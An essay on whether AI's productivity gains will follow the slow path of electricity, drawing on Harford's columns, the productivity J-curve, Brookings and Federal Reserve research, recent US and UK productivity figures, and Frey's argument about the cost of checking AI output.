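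Harford thinks economic theory can explain why people would work longer with a better tool. A freelance programmer, paid by results, might now do ten hours' work in two. She could afford to take the other eight hours off (the income effect), but each hour now earns her five times as much, which gives her a reason to work more (the substitution effect). Economists can't tell from theory alone which effect will be stronger. Her high pay may not last. Once every programmer has the same tool, the price of code could fall to a fifth of what it was, and she would need to work ten hours again to earn her old income. That gives her a reason to work as much as possible in the meantime. Employees may do the same if they expect their company to keep only its most productive programmers.

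His historical examples are less favourable to the technology. Graphic designers used to make slides for special occasions, but PowerPoint led highly paid professionals to make their own, badly. Email is much cheaper than a letter, so people send masses of messages of little value, including in the evenings and at weekends. Photocopiers let students copy articles quickly but not read them any faster, and speeding up one step does little good when another is holding up the work.

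In *Liberated by technology (again)*, first published on 30 September, Harford (2026) asks what happened when machines saved labour in the past. At a Connecticut shirt factory in 1860, 400 workers with sewing machines made as many shirts as 2,000 people sewing by hand. Each worker's output rose from just under five shirts a week to about 24, while weekly pay rose from $3 to $4. So the wage cost of a shirt fell from about 63 cents to 17, and most of the gain went to people other than the workers.

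For the sewing machine's effect on women's lives, he relies on a working paper by the economists Philipp Ager and Davide Coluccia. Sewing machines were so expensive that only industry used them until about 1860, according to Conversable Economist's *did the sewing machine reduce the workload for women* (2026). Ager and Coluccia used detailed records from nineteenth-century Massachusetts and concluded that the machine led working-class women to take more paid jobs and to delay marriage and children. Upper-middle-class women, freed from sewing at home, joined more charities, but mainly they married earlier and had more children.

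Harford then compares two household machines. A washing machine saves a lot of time on each load, but the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in 1983 that families responded by washing their clothes much more often. A dishwasher saves less time per load but probably saved more per household, because people saw no reason to wash dishes more often. The difference is the elasticity of demand, or how strongly demand responds when something becomes cheaper or easier. Processed food is his best example of a real saving. In the 1960s, prosperous American women with degrees spent four to five hours a day preparing, serving and clearing up meals, and women now spend less than one.

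Harford draws three lessons for AI. The first is that the effects of a labour-saving technology are complicated and hard to foresee. The second is that elasticity matters, since people may or may not want much more of something when its cost falls. The third, as he writes in *هل تحررنا التكنولوجيا من جديد؟* (2026), the Arabic translation of the column, is that social progress sometimes comes through people with the basest motives. His example is Isaac Singer, who made his fortune from sewing machines, beat his partner Mary Ann and objected that the machine would remove the only thing that kept women quiet.

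AI can greatly raise productivity even if staff end up working longer hours, as long as the extra output is worth having. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to write a report from five hours to one. If the company then wants twice as many reports, its staff spend two hours on them instead of five. If it wants five times as many, their hours stay the same, which is the case where the elasticity of demand is exactly one. If it wants eight times as many, they spend eight hours. In all three cases, the staff write five times as many reports per hour as before.

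Harford's two columns don't distinguish between these outcomes. More clean clothes are a real benefit, even if nobody gets an afternoon off, though they don't affect the productivity statistics, which leave out unpaid housework. But a company doesn't sell its internal slides and emails, so the time its staff spend on bad slides and needless emails adds to hours worked and not to output. Only this second outcome would stop AI from raising productivity, and the Berkeley study, as Harford describes it, doesn't show how much of the extra work was of this kind.

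This differs from what Harford wrote in 2017. In the factory story, reorganisation was difficult and slow, but the gains followed once owners had done it. The technology workers of 2026 had reorganised their work within a few years, without anyone planning it, by taking over each other's tasks and working through their breaks. If changes like these use up the time that AI saves, weak productivity figures may not mean that gains are still coming, and waiting longer wouldn't help.

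Deliberately redesigning jobs might reduce the need for long hours and constant availability. Harford uses the economist Claudia Goldin's term "greedy jobs" for work, such as corporate law, that pays disproportionately well for both. In pharmacy and primary care, employers have designed the jobs and computer systems so that one qualified person can hand over to another and go home. Harford can imagine AI agents helping with such handovers, but he gives no example of a company that uses them this way. He observes that people in technology are more excited about one brilliant person frantically directing many agents.

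## Whether AI's productivity gains are following the same course

Firms that are adapting to AI may look less productive than they are, because reorganising takes staff away from producing things and statistics don't count that work as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models the resulting dip and later rise in measured productivity.

### How the J-curve works

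Suppose a firm makes 100 units of goods a year, then moves 5 per cent of its labour to redesigning how it works. It pays for the same labour and machines as before, but output falls to 95, so measured total factor productivity (TFP) falls by 5 per cent. The firm is no less efficient, because it is also producing 5 units' worth of redesign, but statisticians count only the goods.

Later the firm finishes the redesign, the workers go back to making goods, and output reaches 108 on the same measured inputs. Measured TFP is now 13.7 per cent above its low point, which overstates the improvement. Part of the rise comes from workers returning to their old jobs. The firm is also using an asset it paid for, the new way of working, which its measured inputs leave out. If that asset has to earn 1 unit a year to cover its cost, true TFP has risen by about 7 per cent.

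| | Before | During redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 95 | 108 |
| Redesign work (uncounted output) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Measured inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly cost of the redesign (uncounted input) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Measured TFP | 100 | 95 | 108 |
| TFP with the redesign counted | 100 | 100 | about 107 |

The J-curve differs from the dynamo story, in which factories before the 1920s really were getting little out of electricity. Under the J-curve, firms can be gaining more than they appear to be, and part of a later boom will be an illusion.

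The early error lowers measured growth only while firms are increasing their hidden investment. If a firm keeps 5 per cent of its labour on redesign for ten years, its measured output falls by 5 per cent in the first year and then falls no further. So if the J-curve effect is lowering measured growth from AI by a percentage point every year, firms must be diverting an extra 1 per cent of output to redesign each year. By the fifth year the total would be 5 per cent of output, which should be large enough to detect.

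Counting hidden investment linked to computers and research spending, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP was 15.9 per cent higher than the official measure at the end of 2017, mainly because of software. The gap was already 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004, so the adjustment adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates, too little to explain why the computer boom faded. They found that AI's effect on measured productivity was "small but growing", but this was four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

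A more recent survey may have captured the early part of the curve. About 750 executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta reported larger productivity gains from AI than the bank's researchers could find in measures such as revenue. According to Bove (2026) in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, the bank attributes the difference to "delayed output realizations". That could be right, but executives who have spent heavily on AI may also overrate it, and a survey like this can't show whether the missing gains are delayed or don't exist.

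### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

The dynamo may not be the right comparison. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), four economists from the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board compare generative AI with three inventions that affected growth in different ways.

The light bulb raised productivity as workplaces adopted it and stopped adding to growth once everyone had one. If AI followed this pattern and made workers 5 per cent more productive over ten years, it would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth for that decade and nothing afterwards. The dynamo added to growth for longer because it improved and led to further inventions, including the redesigned factory. The microscope made research more efficient, so it could raise growth for as long as research went on.

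Baily, Byrne and colleagues conclude that generative AI is like both the dynamo and the microscope. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, they call the evidence for this "suggestive". The evidence that AI keeps improving is good. For example, a graphics chip that cost $299 in 2024 did about fifty times as much computing as a $349 chip from 2007, so the price of computing fell by about 24 per cent a year. They also list many follow-on inventions, such as agents that write and test code.

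The evidence that AI is like the microscope, a tool that makes other research more efficient, is weaker. AI-related patents rose by about half after 2018 and have stayed near that level since 2019. But the rise came before ChatGPT, and patents on AI don't show that AI helps with other research. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research on their earnings calls, which is better evidence of interest than of results.

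The comparison also can't show when the gains will come or how large they will be. More than 80 per cent of firms using generative AI told the consultancy McKinsey in 2025 that they saw no tangible effect on company-wide profits. Baily and colleagues say it is unclear whether firms will reorganise as much as they need to. They point out that earlier kinds of AI caught on mainly in firms that had been digital from the start and had less to change.

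They also raise a problem that the dynamo analogy leaves out. Recent productivity growth already includes the benefits of earlier digital technology, and those benefits may be fading. So generative AI may have to contribute as much as machine learning did just to keep productivity growing at its current rate.

### What the figures show so far

US labour productivity rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in the third quarter alone was 3.6 per cent at an annual rate, but quarterly figures are unreliable. The bureau has revised its initial estimate of second-quarter growth from 1.4 per cent to 2.1 per cent, as reported in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

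Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. This is a real improvement, but the period starts three years before ChatGPT's release, and growth is still well below the roughly 3 per cent a year of the computer boom.

US output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The recent combination of growing output and nearly flat employment, which many people see as a sign of AI at work, is therefore not unusual. The article also reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates that investment in data centres and their equipment accounted for roughly nine tenths of US growth between January and June 2025. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody later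 makes good use of it.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a regime-switching model, which treats the US economy as alternating between long spells of fast and slow productivity growth and estimates the chance that it is now in a fast one. For the last quarter of 2025, the estimate was 57 per cent based on labour productivity but only 21 per cent based on total factor productivity (TFP). The bank's economists think workers are producing more because firms have given them more equipment and software, and that the wider gains in efficiency haven't appeared.

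They found a similar split in the 1990s, when labour productivity began to pull ahead of TFP around mid-1996. They then reran their model using only data up to 1997 to see what it would have shown at the time. Both probabilities were rising, but neither made it clear that a boom had begun. They see this as a reason for "cautious optimism".

The exercise shows that a boom can follow unclear figures, but not how often one does, because the letter's only precedent is the 1990s, when a boom came. Axios' *Why the AI economy might not be 1990s redux* (2025) adds that globalisation and a growing supply of workers also helped the US economy in that decade. These factors explain fast growth with low inflation better than they explain higher output per hour, but they make the 1990s a less reliable guide.

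Today's figures also differ from those of the 1920s, when American manufacturers got much more output from each unit of capital. Heavy spending on equipment with modest TFP growth is closer to the pattern of the decades before 1919. This could mean that AI is at an early stage, or that it is simply expensive for what it does.

Batten compared how much each industry contributed to growth in UK output per hour in 2010–19 and in 2023–25, in *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, an August 2026 post on the blog for Bank of England staff. The contribution of computer programming and consultancy rose from 0.01 to 0.10 percentage points a year. The contribution of information services, which include cloud computing, rose from below zero to 0.06 points. Office and business support also improved, but finance made a negative contribution even though its firms use AI heavily.

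Batten sees a resemblance to the computer boom, when productivity rose first in the industries that made the technology and later in those that used it. But official statistics don't separate AI from the rest of these industries' work, and much else happened in Britain between 2019 and 2023.

Batten also tested whether industries where more firms use AI had improved more. On average they had, but AI use accounted for only about 10 per cent of the differences in improvement between industries. If there were no real link, a pattern this strong would appear by chance about 6 or 7 times in 100. In the study of British industries in the early 1930s, electricity use accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences. Batten says her result shows a correlation, not a cause.

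### The cost of checking

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies work and technology at Oxford, thinks AI will probably raise productivity less than computers did. A spreadsheet can spread a bad input through a whole table, but its arithmetic is reliable, and a search engine returns documents that exist. AI can produce work that is wrong but looks right, so someone who knows the subject has to check it, which Frey calls a "verification tax".

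Faster drafting saves little time once checking takes up most of the job. Suppose a legal brief takes ten hours to write. If AI drafts it in one hour and a lawyer then needs six hours to check it, the job takes seven hours, which saves three. If the next model drafts it in six minutes, the job still takes more than six hours.

Frey relies on two studies. In one, an AI assistant made customer support workers about 14 per cent more productive, with the largest gains among novices. In the other, a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own software projects took about 19 per cent longer when they had AI. Frey attributes the difference to how easy the work was to check. But the workers also differed in experience. The programmers used tools from early 2025, which are far behind the coding agents of late 2026, so the trial is a poor guide to how long checking takes now.

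Karen Feigh, who studies cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, gives a reason the problem might last. Writers usually know when they have finished, but people checking a draft don't know whether it contains an error, so they have trouble knowing when to stop. Wilkins (2026) reports this argument in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* and concludes that checking wipes out any gains from AI. The customer support study shows that this isn't true of all work.

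The best reply to Frey is that firms can make checking easier. Programmers already use automatic tests to catch many mistakes. Frey himself calls for audit trails, records of where claims come from and clear standards of care, and expects them to develop more slowly than AI models. These are complementary investments, like the factory layouts and training that electric motors needed. He writes that AI's potential will remain limited until regulation, professional norms, insurance and the courts catch up, so his argument is more a reason to expect a delay than to expect small eventual gains.

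### Whether AI will be quicker

A factory owner with a working steam plant had good reason to keep it until it wore out. Most firms don't have to replace working equipment to adopt AI, because they can use it over the internet on computers they already own, while other companies build the data centres. This removes what David and Wright thought was the main cause of the delay with electricity.

AI has also spread faster. It took about 36 years after electric motors were first used in a factory for them to supply half of factory power. By the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, half of American workers had used AI at work, according to a Gallup survey that Baily and colleagues cite. But only 13 per cent used it every day, whereas factories that ran on motors used them all day. Estimates for firms vary widely. McKinsey found 88 per cent using AI in November 2025, but it mostly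 asked large corporations. The US Census Bureau's survey, which represents firms of all sizes, found about 17 per cent in March 2026. Most firms don't yet use AI, so they can't have reorganised around it.

AI might also do some of the reorganising, which no electric motor could, and this is the best reason to doubt that AI's productivity gains will take as long as the dynamo's. Baily and colleagues describe how programmers can already hand jobs such as finding bugs and running tests to agents like Anthropic's Claude Code, which reads and changes files by itself. If agents can map a firm's procedures, rewrite its software and test the results, the redesign could take much less time.

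Programming is unusually easy to hand over to an AI agent, though, because the agent can run a program to see whether it works. A hospital has no quick test of whether nurses should make a decision that doctors used to make, and the doctors may object whatever the agent recommends. For firms that were not digital from the start, Baily and colleagues expect the pace and success of reorganisation to strongly affect the size and timing of the gains.

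The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argued that nothing AI companies achieve in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, but that jobs will change radically and people will have to adapt a great deal. He added that his view of AI as a "normal technology" holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

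New firms could avoid much of the difficulty of reorganising, since they have no old procedures or habits to change. The need to reorganise will probably still slow AI's productivity gains, but a forty-year delay looks unlikely because the equipment is already in place and some of the work can be automated.

### What would count against the analogy

People tell the story of the dynamo because electricity eventually succeeded, while technologies of the same era that continued to disappoint get little attention. Baily and colleagues mention more recent cases that fit the story less well, since machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones all matured during a period of modest productivity growth. Their gains may still be on the way, or they may be useful inventions that never produced a surge.

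A defender of the analogy can fairly reply that the evidence for AI's power comes from what it can do today. But the dynamo's success doesn't show how likely AI is to succeed, because estimating that would require counting the technologies that failed as well.

The analogy also gives no date by which AI should raise productivity. In February, the San Francisco Fed (2026) published a timeline with AI and electricity side by side. It dates electricity's transformation of productivity to 1920 and puts two question marks where AI's date would go. The Fed is honest about not knowing the date, but if the date can always move, no run of bad productivity figures can ever count against the argument. Harford's delays of thirty, forty or fifty years, counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, would end in 2052, 2062 or 2072, when few people who make the argument today will still be working.

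In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle suggests a different sign to look for. She says the price of a transformational technology keeps falling dramatically. In the mid-nineteenth century, for example, people had to work for three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light, and by the late twentieth century they had to work for less than half a second. If the price of doing a given task with AI stopped falling, that would be a bad sign. But the light bulb is the standard example of an invention whose effect on growth fades, so falling prices can't show that AI is like the dynamo.

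A better test would measure AI's progress by how widely it is used instead of how many years have passed. American manufacturing productivity surged in the decade after electric motors came to supply half of factory power. The analogy would fail if growth in total factor productivity still hadn't picked up ten years after half of workers were using AI every day and their firms had redesigned jobs, training and procedures to suit it. Before looking at the results, economists would have to record which firms had reorganised.

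Comparing firms could give an answer sooner. If the gains depend on reorganisation, firms that redesign their work around AI should become more productive than similar firms that only buy the software, and the gap should widen over several years, as it seemed to with computers. New firms built around AI should do especially well. If neither happens, old ways of working are probably not the reason AI's productivity gains have been slow.

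The analogy would also fail if AI raised productivity sharply within a few years while most firms kept their old jobs and procedures. Harford's lesson that the large gains depend on reorganising work would then be wrong.
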